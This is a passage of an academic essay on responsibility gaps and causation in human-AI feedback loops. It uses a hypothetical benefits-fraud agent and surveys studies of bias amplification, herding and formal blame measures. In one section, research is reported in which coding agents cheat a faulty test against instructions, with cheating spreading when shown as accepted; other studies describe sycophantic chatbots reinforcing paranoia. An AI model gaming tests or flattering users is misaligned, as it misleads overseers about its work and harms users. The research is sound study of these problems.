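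In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, Königs (2022) argues that a responsibility gap exists only if nobody is responsible for a harm and the system's autonomy is the reason. He imagines an engineer who sends out a vehicle whose behaviour she cannot predict and makes no effort to anticipate the risks. If it injures bystanders, she is plainly to blame. Anyone who believes in responsibility gaps must therefore describe conduct that would deserve blame if an ordinary machine had caused the harm, but does not because the machine was autonomous. Careless and malicious conduct does not qualify, because autonomy does not excuse it. Careful conduct does not seem to qualify either, since we would not normally blame a careful person for an accident with an ordinary machine. Königs does not rule gaps out, but he thinks nobody has explained when they occur.

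He adds that any remaining gaps would do little harm. If gaps never arise from carelessness, careless people still face blame, punishment and a duty to compensate their victims, which answers the common fear that people who cannot be blamed will stop taking care. Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, replies that a responsibility gap nobody need worry about makes no sense. The disagreement is partly about the word "gap", and *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) proposes replacing the concept with two narrower ones, one about knowledge and one about control.

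A more serious difficulty is that Königs's argument depends on knowing what counts as careful conduct. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci raise this objection against writers who compare failures of AI systems with the collapse of a well-built bridge. Engineers have standards of care for bridges, but it is disputed whether anyone can set them for AI systems. Königs also sets aside the problem of many hands and has his engineer do everything herself, whereas in a mixed loop a careful vendor may depend on caseworkers whom somebody else has rushed.

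Most of these points fit the conclusion of Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, that some harms are blameless and that we can indirectly blame designers, manufacturers, regulators and others for the rest. They think it matters more whether the machine's level of risk is morally acceptable. That seems right for the agent when the agency buys it, but a feedback loop can raise the risk afterwards, so somebody has to keep checking whether it is still acceptable.

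### Foreseeing an outcome and foreseeing its kind

Much of the disagreement between Matthias and his critics is about what a party must foresee. Matthias notes in a footnote that 97 percent of elevators operate within 1 percent of their best performance, but he denies that such a fact helps settle who is responsible, because it does not guarantee against error. Himmelreich replies, in effect, that a commander needs no such guarantee. Everyone knows that weapons sometimes hit the wrong target, and armed forces test new weapons and tell commanders how often they fail.

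Matthias is right that the statistic does not predict the executive's half-hour wait, but blame for taking a risk rarely depends on such a prediction. We blame a driver who runs red lights even though they can't foresee whom they will hit.

It is hard to say how specifically a party must be able to foresee an outcome. The knowledge condition would excuse nobody if it required only foreseeing that "something could go wrong", which is true of any action, but it would excuse everybody if it required foreseeing that "the office will accuse a cleaner with three employers in January". A reasonable test is whether a party that foresaw the outcome under a given description would have known which precaution to take. The risk that the agent would reproduce mistakes in the confirmed cases passes this test, because a party that foresaw it would have known that a random sample of claims was a better source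 of examples. Knowing that all software has bugs would not have helped. Himmelreich suggests that we may expect more foresight from people when the stakes are high or when their role includes deciding on behalf of others, and both apply to a public agency that can stop people's income. The choice of description also matters to a proposed proof that some loops leave responsibility unassigned, because the proof caps each party's responsibility by what it could foresee.

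### Tracing blame to an earlier choice

A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, yet we blame the driver for the crash because of the earlier decision to drink before driving. Under this tracing principle, a person who lacks knowledge or control now may be to blame for an earlier choice that removed it. In *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023) state the principle as a limit on excuses, so that ignorance or lack of control excuses a person only if they are not to blame for it.

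Under the principle, people who never accused a claimant can still be blamed. The engineer who set up the loop chose to use only confirmed cases when other sources were available. Whoever tunes the agent each month chooses again, with a longer record to look at. Suppose that by June a tribunal has overturned thirty accusations, most of them against people with irregular earnings, and the head of the agency reads the figures and keeps the loop running. Even if the head had no part in designing the loop, the head has a weaker excuse than the engineer, who chose before this evidence existed.

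Each earlier choice must itself meet the conditions for blame. If the engineer could not reasonably have known what the loop would do, tracing the outcome back to the engineer's choice still leaves no one to blame. The choice must also carry a foreseeable risk of the relevant kind. People know that drinking impairs driving, but someone who takes a job reviewing fraud scores may not know that the work could change what she counts as fraud.

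Responsibility is harder to trace when judgement changes gradually. The drunk driver made a few choices on one evening, but the caseworker confirmed several hundred claims. Each confirmation may have weakened her judgement a little, and it was already weaker when she made the later ones. If we trace the December accusation back through these steps, we arrive at January, when her judgement was still sound but she had done almost nothing to cause the change.

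Tracing responsibility through a loop can also lead back to the starting point. The caseworker's mistake came partly from a high score, which came partly from earlier confirmations, including her own. To avoid going in circles, we have to find a choice that the loop did not produce. The vendor's original choice of examples is one. The clearance target may not be one if the manager cut the time for each file in May because the agent had doubled the number of flags. The manager could still have refused to cut the time, but we should consider the pressure from the extra flags when judging that decision.

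### Meaningful human control

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a standard for autonomous systems that they call meaningful human control. As Lang and colleagues summarize it, the standard has two conditions. The system's behaviour must track human interests or, as Himmelreich puts it, respond to moral reasons. We must also be able to trace that behaviour to people who understand both how the system works and its moral significance, so having a person who can press a button is not enough.

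The benefits office fails the second condition because the necessary understanding is split between the vendor's engineers and the manager, and no one person has all of it. The engineers understand the update but know little about what an accusation does to a claimant, while the manager knows how an accusation affects claimants but does not understand the update.

The first condition is harder to judge in a loop. Suppose an auditor compares the agent's scores with the caseworkers' findings to check whether the agent responds to human reasons, and the two agree more closely every month. The agent may have learned the caseworkers' standards, but it is equally possible that the caseworkers have learned the agent's. To tell which, the auditor needs findings from outside the loop, such as those of investigators who have never seen the scores.

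### A caseworker who now believes the accusation

In January the caseworker knew that a file like the cleaner's required a phone call, even though she did not make one. By December, after months with the agent, she regards having several employers and irregular pay as good evidence of fraud. For once she has time to read a whole file, and she wrongly accuses its subject, a night porter with two other jobs. She would have done so without seeing his score. Experiments in which people and AI systems interact over many rounds are relevant to how common this kind of drift is.

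The caseworker no longer has a view of her own that she could act on, so she is not simply deferring to the agent. Lang and colleagues describe a radiologist who does have such a view. He thinks a tumour may be malignant but accepts an AI system's finding that it is benign, because the system has been right before when they disagreed, and the patient dies.

*When No One Owns the Judgment* (Ye, 2026), a workshop position paper, describes a related problem, "contribution dissolution". An AI system may shape a person's goals, criteria and intermediate judgements, so that nobody can separate the person's contribution from the system's by looking at the finished work. One of Ye's examples is peer review. The machine-learning conference ICML used hidden prompts to look for forbidden AI use by reviewers, then rejected hundreds of submissions in connection with reviews that appeared to break its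 rules. Ye objects that detecting AI use shows little about whether a reviewer could defend the review. In Ye's view, a reviewer may adopt a model-written criticism if the reviewer has assessed it independently. Ye therefore wants institutions to identify the decisions for which some person must understand the judgement, endorse it and take responsibility for its consequences.

Ye's test would catch the caseworker who signs a file she has not understood. It might miss her in December, when she can explain why she suspects the porter, endorses the accusation and will defend it to a tribunal. Her defence would sound independent to anyone who did not know where her standard came from, and she may not know either. The test settles whom the porter can ask for reasons, but it does not settle her blame. To judge that, it helps to compare her with colleagues who make the same mistake for other reasons.

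One colleague made an accusation based on forged records. Her standard of evidence is sound, and she would withdraw the accusation if shown the forgery. If she took reasonable care, the forger is to blame rather than her. The caseworker whose standard of evidence has drifted already has accurate records, so correcting the facts would not change her mind.

A bad instructor taught a recent recruit that people with several employers are usually cheating. The recruit has the wrong standard too, but she never had a better one to compare it with, and we would mostly blame the instructor or whoever appointed him. The drifted caseworker did once have a better standard, and she might have noticed that she had stopped wanting to phone employers. But her position is worse than the recruit's in one way, because nobody ever told her to change her standard, so there was no lesson she could have questioned.

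Suppose a colleague could choose her instructor and picked the one known for getting people through forty files a day, because she wanted the bonus. She sincerely believes what he taught her, but she knowingly and freely gave up careful training, so tracing supports blaming her. The drifted caseworker is slightly like this colleague, since her own confirmations helped train the agent that then trained her. But the caseworker supplied only a few of the examples, may not have known that the vendor used them, and could not choose a different agent.

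Her blame for the December accusation therefore depends largely on what she learned during the year. If she knew about the tribunal's reversals and explained them away, her ignorance is partly her own fault. If the office never told her about them, it is hard to say when she should have stopped trusting her own judgment. Either way, she is to blame for any check she knowingly skipped in January when she could have made it, though, as usual, the target partly excuses her.

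Some philosophers would blame her more. Himmelreich mentions theories on which we are responsible for whatever reflects our own judgements and attitudes, whether or not we had control over it. The December accusation reflects her judgement completely. On these theories, the more the loop changes her, the more fully the accusation is hers, which seems wrong because it benefits those who built the loop. Defenders can answer that nobody chooses the upbringing that formed their judgement, so if her history excuses her, everyone's does too. But most people have had many influences and some chance to compare them, whereas for a year the caseworker's main source of examples was an agent that was learning from her office.

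The manager and the vendor are more like the colleague who chose her instructor. They decided what the caseworker would spend the year looking at, and either could have had her judge a few old files each month without scores and compared the results with her January findings. If they could reasonably have foreseen that reviewing one system's output all day would change a reviewer's standards, we can trace the accusation against the porter to their failure to check. Otherwise, if nobody ignored a warning during the year, perhaps nobody is to blame, though the porter is still owed an explanation and his money.

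## Evidence that people and AI agents change each other over repeated rounds

Whether the manager and the vendor could have foreseen the caseworker's drift depends partly on what anyone knew about it. Researchers had long known that AI systems pick up biases from people. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) was the first study to test the reverse. Its experiments, with 1,401 participants, found that a biased AI system made people more biased.

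### Learning a bias from an AI system

In the first experiment, people saw twelve faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were sadder, but the first 50 participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time. This slight bias mostly faded with practice.

Glickman and Sharot trained a neural network on the group's 5,000 answers and tested it on new sets of faces, and it labelled 65% of them "more sad". The network exaggerated the bias because the answers were inconsistent, matching the truth only 63% of the time. When the faces don't reliably predict the label, a network can score better by favouring the more common label. The researchers checked this explanation with artificial labels. When the labels were accurate except for 3% switched to "more sad", the network's bias was also 3%. When the labels were random with the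 same 3% bias, it labelled every set "more sad". In the benefits office, hurried checks produce inconsistent findings, which could turn a small bias in the vendor's examples into a large one in the scores.

Another 50 people then judged 150 sets alone and 300 more with the network. In each trial with the network, they gave a first answer, saw the network's answer and could then change their own. Working alone, they had called 49.9% of the sets sad. With the network, the share of first answers that were "sad" rose from 50.7% in the first block of trials to 61.4% in the last. They had begun to make the system's mistake before seeing its output, as the caseworker did with the night porter.

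To find out why, Glickman and Sharot tested three more groups of 50 people. One group saw other people's answers, one saw other people's answers labeled as an AI's, and one saw the network's answers labeled as human.

| Source of the answers | What participants believed | Own "more sad" answers, first and last block | Changed their answer when the partner disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 50.7%, 61.4% | 33% |
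| AI | A person | 50.5%, 55.3% | 17% |
| People | AI | 49.0%, 54.6% | 32% |
| People | A person | No significant rise (51.5% on average) | 11% |

Both the AI's stronger bias and the belief that the answers came from an AI made people more biased over time. Telling participants that other people's answers came from an AI nearly tripled how often they gave way to those answers. How an office describes an agent to its caseworkers may therefore affect how far they defer to it.

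In a second experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right. One algorithm overestimated by about 25 points, one was always correct, and one was noisy but unbiased. When participants worked with the biased algorithm, their own estimates were 2.7 points too high, compared with 0.6 at the start. This effect was modest, but in a longer follow-up it grew with each block and averaged 5 points. The accurate algorithm gradually improved people's judgement, reducing their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points in the main experiment and by 3.6 points in a longer one. Participants gave every estimate before seeing the algorithm's, so they could not have been copying it.

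Participants were poor judges of how much the algorithms had influenced them. They rated the accurate algorithm as more influential than the biased one, although both had changed their judgement equally. They rated the biased algorithm about as influential as the noisy one, which had not biased them at all. These results support a caseworker's claim in December that she noticed nothing, but they are a weaker defence for her manager, who could have compared her findings with those from January.

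The third experiment used Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. It produced White men 85% of the time when asked for pictures of a financial manager. Participants chose a White man as the most likely financial manager in 32% of trials before seeing these images and in 38% afterwards. People who saw abstract patterns instead showed no significant change.

The faces experiment was a chain, not a complete loop. One group's answers trained the network, which then influenced a second group, but nobody retrained the network on the second group's answers. The experiments also covered only a few hundred judgements, with a small bonus at stake, and Glickman and Sharot do not know how long the bias lasts. A caseworker's months of exposure could deepen the bias, though her training, her colleagues or tribunal rulings might counteract it.

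### Following a recommendation on the screen

People can also adopt a system's bias without learning it gradually. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues gave 528 people four minutes at a time to read five résumés and choose three candidates for interview. The researchers matched candidates on quality and indicated race through names and membership of student and cultural groups. In some rounds, participants saw simulated AI recommendations, which could favour White candidates, non-White candidates or neither.

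*AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025) reports that participants chose mostly White candidates 49.3% of the time without AI recommendations, and 90.4% of the time when the AI favoured White candidates for high-status jobs. When the AI went against racial stereotypes and favoured non-White candidates, participants chose mostly non-White candidates 90.7% of the time.

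Wilson and Caliskan conclude that people cannot adequately identify and correct such bias. One reason may be that the candidates were so evenly matched that no single choice looked wrong. The bias showed only across many choices, and a recruiter filling one vacancy would not see enough of them to notice it. Wilson and colleagues also found that even people who considered the recommendations low in quality or unimportant could follow the bias in some circumstances.

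Participants resisted the biased recommendations only weakly. HR Dive reports that their choices matched moderately biased recommendations and were slightly less biased than severely biased ones. Taking a test of unconscious associations beforehand raised their selection of candidates who did not fit the stereotype by 13%. Employers can therefore help reviewers resist bias, and a reviewer who gets no such help has a better excuse for biased choices.

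The experiment is evidence that people defer to AI recommendations, but not that their own preferences drift. Participants could see the recommendations when they decided, and nobody tested whether the preference remained once the recommendations were gone. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) treats the result as one link in a retraining loop like the one in the benefits office, but Wilson and colleagues tested only that link. They found that previous hiring experience made no difference, which is a reason not to assume that professionals are immune. But each participant took part in at most four rounds, which involved far fewer decisions than a recruiter makes in a year.

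The effort needed to correct an AI's errors also affects how many of them people accept. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people review AI-suggested figures for greenhouse gas emissions in company reports. Participants accepted more wrong suggestions when they had to correct the errors they flagged. Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect, while people who were sceptical of AI caught more errors. Developers train later models on data reviewed this way, so errors that reviewers accept can reappear in those models' suggestions.

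### Beliefs that a user and a chatbot reinforce in each other

In a conversation, a user and a chatbot can both change within minutes, because whatever the user writes becomes part of the chatbot's input. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) takes its title from the psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and strengthen in each other. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their replies, and people tend to like agreement, so chatbots lean towards agreeing. Users give extra weight to anything that supports what they already believe. When a chatbot agrees with a suspicious user, the user becomes more confident and writes more suspiciously, which makes the next reply more suspicious too.

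Dohnány and colleagues simulated 300 conversations between two copies of GPT-4o-mini. One copy played a user with some degree of paranoia whose colleagues had not invited them to lunch, and the other played the chatbot. A separate copy rated each message for paranoia. The chatbot's paranoia predicted the user's in the next message with a coefficient of 0.37, and the user's predicted the chatbot's with a coefficient of 0.45. The product of the two is about 0.17, so if the coefficients capture cause and effect, about a sixth of any rise in the user's paranoia returns to the user after one exchange, in addition to any paranoia that persists by itself.

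No human users took part, and the researchers had instructed some of the chatbots to reinforce paranoia. Two of the researchers have seen similar patterns among patients in British clinics, but acknowledge that causes are hard to infer from anecdotal reports. The researchers call many aspects of their proposal speculative and do not know how common the process is. It also remains untested in ordinary office work, such as when a caseworker keeps asking an agent for more signs of undeclared income.

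According to Dohnány and colleagues, users typically underestimate how readily chatbots agree with them, and some are less able to resist that agreement. People with psychosis, for example, are prone to forming confident beliefs on little evidence. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarizes a 2026 experiment by Cheng and colleagues, in which flattering AI made people less willing to take responsibility and repair conflicts, and more trusting of the AI.

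### How records come to reflect where officers went

A feedback loop can go wrong even if nobody's judgement changes. The classic example is predictive policing software, which uses past crime records to decide where to send patrols. In 2016, Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated such software in Oakland, California, and found that it kept sending officers back to the same neighbourhoods. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explained why, using a model based on drawing coloured balls from an urn.

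Imagine one officer and two neighbourhoods, A and B. Red balls stand for crimes on record in A, and black balls for crimes on record in B. Each day runs as follows:

1. Draw a ball at random. If it is red, the officer patrols A, and if it is black, B.
2. Put the ball back.
3. If the officer finds a crime, add another ball of the same colour. Otherwise add nothing.

Suppose the two neighbourhoods have the same crime rate and the urn starts with one ball of each colour. The first recorded crime is equally likely to come from either neighbourhood. Say it comes from A. The urn now holds two red balls and one black, so the probability that the officer visits A and records the next crime there is 2/3. If that happens, the probability rises to 3/4. The chance that the first ten recorded crimes all come from the same neighbourhood is 2 in 11, or about 18%. If the officer chose by tossing a fair coin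 every morning instead, the chance would be 1 in 512.

Ensign and colleagues show that the share of red balls eventually settles at a random level that depends on the starting balls and not on crime. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every level is equally likely. If it starts with 600 red balls and 400 black, the share will almost certainly stay close to 60%, even though the neighbourhoods are identical. More patrols never correct the old record, because they are assigned using that record.

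A small real difference makes things worse. Suppose a patrol finds a crime 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B. If *s* is B's current share of the balls, the probability that the next recorded crime comes from B is

0.11*s* / (0.11*s* + 0.10(1 − *s*)).

When *s* is 0.5, the formula gives 0.524, which would be the right share of patrols for B. But once *s* reaches 0.524, the formula gives about 0.55. The result is always higher than *s*, so B's share keeps rising. Ensign and colleagues prove that in the long run the officer goes only to B.

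Residents call the police whether or not an officer is nearby, so their reports partly correct the problem. In a simulation based on two Oakland areas, estimated drug use implied that the first area should get 56.7% of patrols. With only the crimes that officers discovered, the urn model assigned every patrol to that area. Giving residents' reports equal weight reduced the error but did not eliminate it.

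The remedy is to discount discoveries in heavily patrolled places. After each discovery, the model draws a second ball from the urn and records the crime only if the two colours differ. If the officer spends 90% of days in A, the rule discards 90% of discoveries in A and only 10% in B, which cancels the effect of the patrols. This worked in the simulations, but it relies on discovered and reported crimes tracking the true crime rates, and Ensign and colleagues acknowledge considerable evidence that crime reporting is skewed.

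Every record in this urn model is true, so an officer who checked their own entries would find nothing wrong, and refusing to record real crimes would not be a good solution. People who can compare the records with the patrol schedule are the ones who could notice the loop. The problem is worse at the benefits office, where the records themselves can be false because a caseworker can confirm a fraud that never happened. But the office's vendor could have read about this kind of loop, because the analysis has been public since 2017.

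Later work extended the idea to decisions that change the outcome itself. Baumann describes a simulation that starts with an unbiased model, whose decisions raise or lower the chance of a positive result by 20%. After retraining on those results, the model predicted the outcomes it had helped to produce. On a scale from 0 to 1, its predictions settled at about 0.2 too high for one group and 0.2 too low for the other. Testing may not reveal such a problem, because a loop can bias the data used to test a system as well as the data used to train it, as *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) points out. If the vendor tested each update against confirmed cases, an agent that had learned the office's mistakes would score well.

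### AI agents that influence one another

Groups of AI agents can form loops like the urn's without any people. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026), agents chose four songs from 48 titles, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. Some agents decided independently, while others saw how many recommendations each song already had. These counts correspond to the balls in the urn. In one version, the list put the most popular songs first.

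The experiment tested 13 language models, with eight separate groups of 720 agents for each version of the counts. In every model, the counts shifted recommendations away from what independent agents preferred, and separate groups running the same model favoured different songs. When the list was ordered by popularity, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later success better than its independent appeal did, in every model.

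Hashemi and colleagues compared these results with a 2006 experiment in which people downloaded unfamiliar songs. In 15 of 16 human groups, later choices moved closer to the songs' independent appeal. The AI groups did not consistently correct themselves in this way. The comparison is rough because the people listened to music while the agents read lyrics. More capable models herded less but did not reliably correct themselves either. If an office has several agents review a claim and each sees the earlier verdicts, it should not treat their agreement as several independent opinions.

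Agents can also learn from one another to break rules. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test and told agents to report any task they could not complete. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. The rate was 94% among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted" in a shared record, and 4% among those that saw only honest work.

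Even when an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat but left it on the record, 34% of the agents that saw it still cheated. A warning from an honest agent worked much better if it came before the cheat was approved. After the same warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record gave no verdict on the earlier cheat, but 82% did if it showed the cheat as accepted. In networks of 256 agents, where no submission carried an "accepted" label, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

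Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, and the result did not hold for every model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Because a model could resist under the same instructions, whoever deploys the agents is partly responsible for the choice of model. They are also partly responsible for the rule for marking work as accepted. In one experiment, merely telling lone agents that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests led 30 of 68 to cheat, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and no such message.

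These agents changed their behaviour without any retraining. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the gap nearly closed, to 39% against 32%. Vaid studied only programming tasks, without human participants, and leaves open whether an accepted cheat would have a lasting effect if it entered a training set. The vendor in the benefits office runs a similar risk with every monthly update.

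## What counts as a cause inside a loop

Glickman and Sharot could show that a biased AI system had changed people's judgement because other participants did the same task without it. An inquiry into the benefits office has no second office for comparison, so it has to work out what would have happened there if somebody had acted differently. It also needs a test for deciding from such counterfactuals what counts as a cause.

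### Tests for a cause

Under the but-for test, an act causes an injury if and only if the injury would not have happened without the act. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, traces the idea to David Hume and thinks it may be the most widely used test of causation in tort cases. The test works well in the cleaner's case. The office would not have accused the cleaner without the caseworker's confirmation, and the claim would not have reached the caseworker without the high score, so the confirmation and the score were both causes.

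The test fails when two causes would each have been enough. Suppose lightning strikes a forest just as an arsonist drops a match, and either alone would have burned the forest down. Removing just one would not have prevented the fire, so under the test neither is a cause.

Lawyers have an alternative called NESS, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Hart and Honoré first described it, and the legal scholar Richard Wright developed it to repair the but-for test. An event is a cause if it belongs to a set of actual events that were together sufficient for the outcome but would not have been sufficient without it. The match and the dry wood were enough for a fire, and the dry wood alone was not, so the match was a cause. The lightning was a cause for the same reason. Porter and colleagues use this test.

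Halpern objects that NESS doesn't define "sufficient". In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's would have done so a moment later. A perfectly aimed throw sounds sufficient to break a bottle, so NESS seems to make Billy a cause even though his rock hit nothing. The but-for test also fails, because it doesn't count Suzy as a cause when the bottle would have broken without her.

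Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl approached both problems with a structural causal model, a set of equations that each give the value of one variable in terms of others. To compute a counterfactual, we replace one equation with a fixed value, such as "Suzy does not throw", and solve the rest again. On the Halpern–Pearl definition, an act is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

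1. The act and the outcome both happened.
2. We can set other variables so that the outcome depends on the act. As long as the act stands, these settings must leave the outcome in place, even if we return variables on the path from the act to the outcome to the values they really had.
3. The act includes nothing superfluous, so "dropping a match and sneezing" does not count as a cause of a fire.

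To test whether Suzy's throw was a cause, we suppose that Billy does not throw. The bottle then breaks if she throws and stays whole if she doesn't, so her throw was a cause. To test Billy's throw, we suppose that Suzy does not throw, and whether the bottle breaks then depends on whether he throws. But his rock never actually hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed, the bottle stays whole even when he throws, so his throw was not a cause.

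We get this answer only if the model has a variable for whether Billy's rock hits. If it includes only who threw and whether the bottle broke, nothing distinguishes the two throws, and both count as causes. Halpern considers this dependence on the model an advantage, because people can then argue about which model fits the facts, as they already do in court. But it also gives a lot of influence to whoever builds the model. An inquiry that left the clearance target out of its model of the benefits office could never find that the target caused anything, just as oxygen cannot be a cause in a model of a forest fire that simply assumes it is present.

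Researchers have not agreed on one definition. In *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, Beckers (2021) argues that checking definitions against people's intuitions about problem cases cannot produce a consensus alone. He combines that strategy with the idea behind NESS, obtains twelve new definitions and recommends one of them. *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2020) argues that structural equations can make NESS precise, although Wright is sceptical of such formal accounts.

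### How close a party was to being decisive

These tests all give a yes or a no. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern add a score called the degree of responsibility. It is 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the party. A party that is not a cause scores 0. If a candidate wins a vote 11–0, five other voters have to switch before one more switch would change the result, so each voter scores 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each voter in the majority is decisive and scores 1.

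The mistaken confirmations in the benefits office resemble votes. If 500 were enough to tilt the scores and the caseworkers supplied 800, we would have to remove 300 others before any one of them became decisive. We could also treat each caseworker's whole record as a single variable. Suppose 40 caseworkers each made 20 mistaken confirmations. Removing 15 caseworkers' records would leave exactly 500 confirmations, and any remaining caseworker would be decisive.

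| Case | Other changes needed (*k*) | Score of each | All scores added up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters in an 11–0 win | 5 | 1/6 | 1.83 |
| Majority voters in a 6–5 win | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| 800 confirmations, 500 enough | 300 | 1/301 | 2.66 |
| 40 caseworkers, 20 confirmations each | 15 | 1/16 | 2.5 |

Each score measures how close a party was to being able to change the outcome alone. The scores do not add up to one, so they are not shares of the outcome. Halpern admits that the definition is naive and mentions alternatives, such as halving the score for each further change needed, but he also cites some evidence that people's judgments of responsibility roughly match the definition.

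Chockler and Halpern also define a "degree of blame", which is the degree of responsibility a party could have expected to have, given what it believed before acting. In a firing squad of ten, suppose one member has live bullets and nobody in the squad knows who. That member has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. The degree of blame can also be based on what a party *should* have believed. Suppose the vendor's engineer saw a 10% chance that the updates would reproduce caseworkers' mistakes, in which case the choice of examples would be decisive. The engineer's degree of blame is 0.1, but if a competent engineer would have put the chance at 60%, an inquiry could reasonably use 0.6. This puts a number on foreseeability, but it falls well short of moral blame, because Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and the alternatives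 a party had, which they think moral judgements require.

### Unrolling the loop

Halpern restricts his definitions to models without cycles, where we can compute the variables one after another. In the benefits office, the agent's error and the caseworkers' error depend on each other, but Halpern notes that a different choice of variables often removes such a cycle. Here we can use separate variables for each month, so that January's scores affect January's findings, which affect February's scores, and no variable causes itself. Bongers, Forré and colleagues (2021) likewise observe in *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables* that the processes underlying a feedback system have no causal cycles over time.

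Some invented numbers show how this works. Let *m* be how many points too high the agent scores people with irregular earnings, and let *h* be how many points too harshly the caseworkers judge the same people. The agent has an error of 1 point of its own. The vendor's updates pass on 0.8 of the caseworkers' error to the agent, and the caseworkers pick up 0.8 of the agent's error:

*m* = 1 + 0.8*h*

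*h* = 0.8*m*

In the unrolled version, the *h* in the top equation is last month's value. If the caseworkers start with no error, *m* is 1 in January and *h* is 0.8. In February, *m* is 1 + 0.8 × 0.8, or 1.64. *m* reaches 2.05 in March, 2.59 in June and 2.76 in December. The loop gain is the fraction of an error that returns to its source after one trip round the loop, here 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. In the simulated conversations about paranoia, the corresponding figure was about 0.17.

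We can use the unrolled model to trace the effect of a single event. Suppose the caseworkers were one point harsher than usual in January, for a reason unrelated to the agent. That adds 0.8 points to the agent's error in February, 0.51 in March and less than 0.01 by December, or about 2.2 points in total. The extra harshness had most of its effect by the end of April. Someone accused in December could blame very little of their score on it, though it could have made the difference if the score was within a hundredth of a point of the level at which the agent flags a claim. The error was still high in December because the vendor and the caseworkers kept passing it on every month.

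To do this for a real office, an inquiry would need dated records of every version of the agent, the examples used in each update, the scores the caseworkers saw, and the claims they cleared as well as those they confirmed. It would also need to establish what each party knew when it acted. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, set out a model for several agents acting in turn or together. Each action depends on what the agent knows, which depends on its earlier actions and observations, and chance can affect every step. They change one action and run the model again with the same chance events to find out what would have happened.

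Even perfect records may not be enough for this, because they don't show how chance would have affected an action that nobody took. Bongers and colleagues give a medical example in which treated and untreated patients have the same range of results, and one untreated patient did badly. Treatment would not have helped this patient if each patient's result is the same with or without it, but probably would have helped if the two results are unrelated. A randomized trial cannot distinguish these possibilities, because no patient is both treated and untreated. Similarly, nobody can observe how the caseworker would have judged the same file on the same morning with a lower score. An inquiry has to make an assumption about this and should state it, since Triantafyllou and colleagues warn that the choice of model can significantly affect claims about causes.

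Unrolling also leaves open which definition of cause to use, and this matters more when the parties react to one another. In an example that Triantafyllou and colleagues discuss, a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee. An assassin, who poisons the coffee only if it already contains the antidote, then adds poison, and the victim survives. The Halpern–Pearl definition makes the antidote a cause of survival, because if we hold the poisoning fixed and remove the antidote, the victim dies. But without the antidote, the assassin would not have added the poison. Holding other people's actions fixed can mislead when those actions were responses, as most actions in a loop are.

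Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a definition that takes account of what each agent knew when it acted. They compared it with older definitions in simulations of a card game. Under the Halpern–Pearl definition, at least two actions violated their condition on what can count as part of a cause in most games with 12 actions. Correcting for such problems changed the agents' degrees of responsibility by a maximum total of 50% to 112%, depending on the scoring method.

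### Solving for the equilibrium

If we want to know where the loop ends up, we can drop the dates and require both equations to hold at once. Replacing *h* with 0.8*m* gives *m* = 1 + 0.64*m*, so

*m* = 1/(1 − 0.64) = 2.78.

The caseworkers' error settles at 0.8 × 2.78, or 2.22. We get the same value for *m* by adding the agent's own error to what returns on each trip around the loop, 1 + 0.64 + 0.64² and so on. Bongers and colleagues give the general condition under which a set of linear equations like these has exactly one solution, and show that such a series gives that solution if the feedback is weak enough.

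To use an equilibrium model, the inquiry needs the strength of each link and the size of the original error, but not the month-by-month history that an unrolled model requires. Sometimes an equilibrium model can answer a counterfactual exactly. Bongers and colleagues use the example of a market in which price affects supply and demand, and the price settles where the two are equal. If each extra pound on the price reduces demand by two units, then supplying ten more units would have lowered the price by five pounds, whatever else was affecting demand that day. But the inquiry cannot use an equilibrium model of the benefits office to work out what one careless confirmation did in March.

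A loop may also have no equilibrium. Bongers and colleagues give the equations *x* = *y* + 1 and *y* = *x*, which no pair of numbers satisfies. The office's loop would have no equilibrium if both links passed on the whole error, making the loop gain 1. The agent's error would then grow by a point every month. With a loop gain of 1.25, the equation has the solution −4, but the real error would keep growing and never reach it. An inquiry that solved the equation without unrolling it might conclude that the agent favoured the people it was harming.

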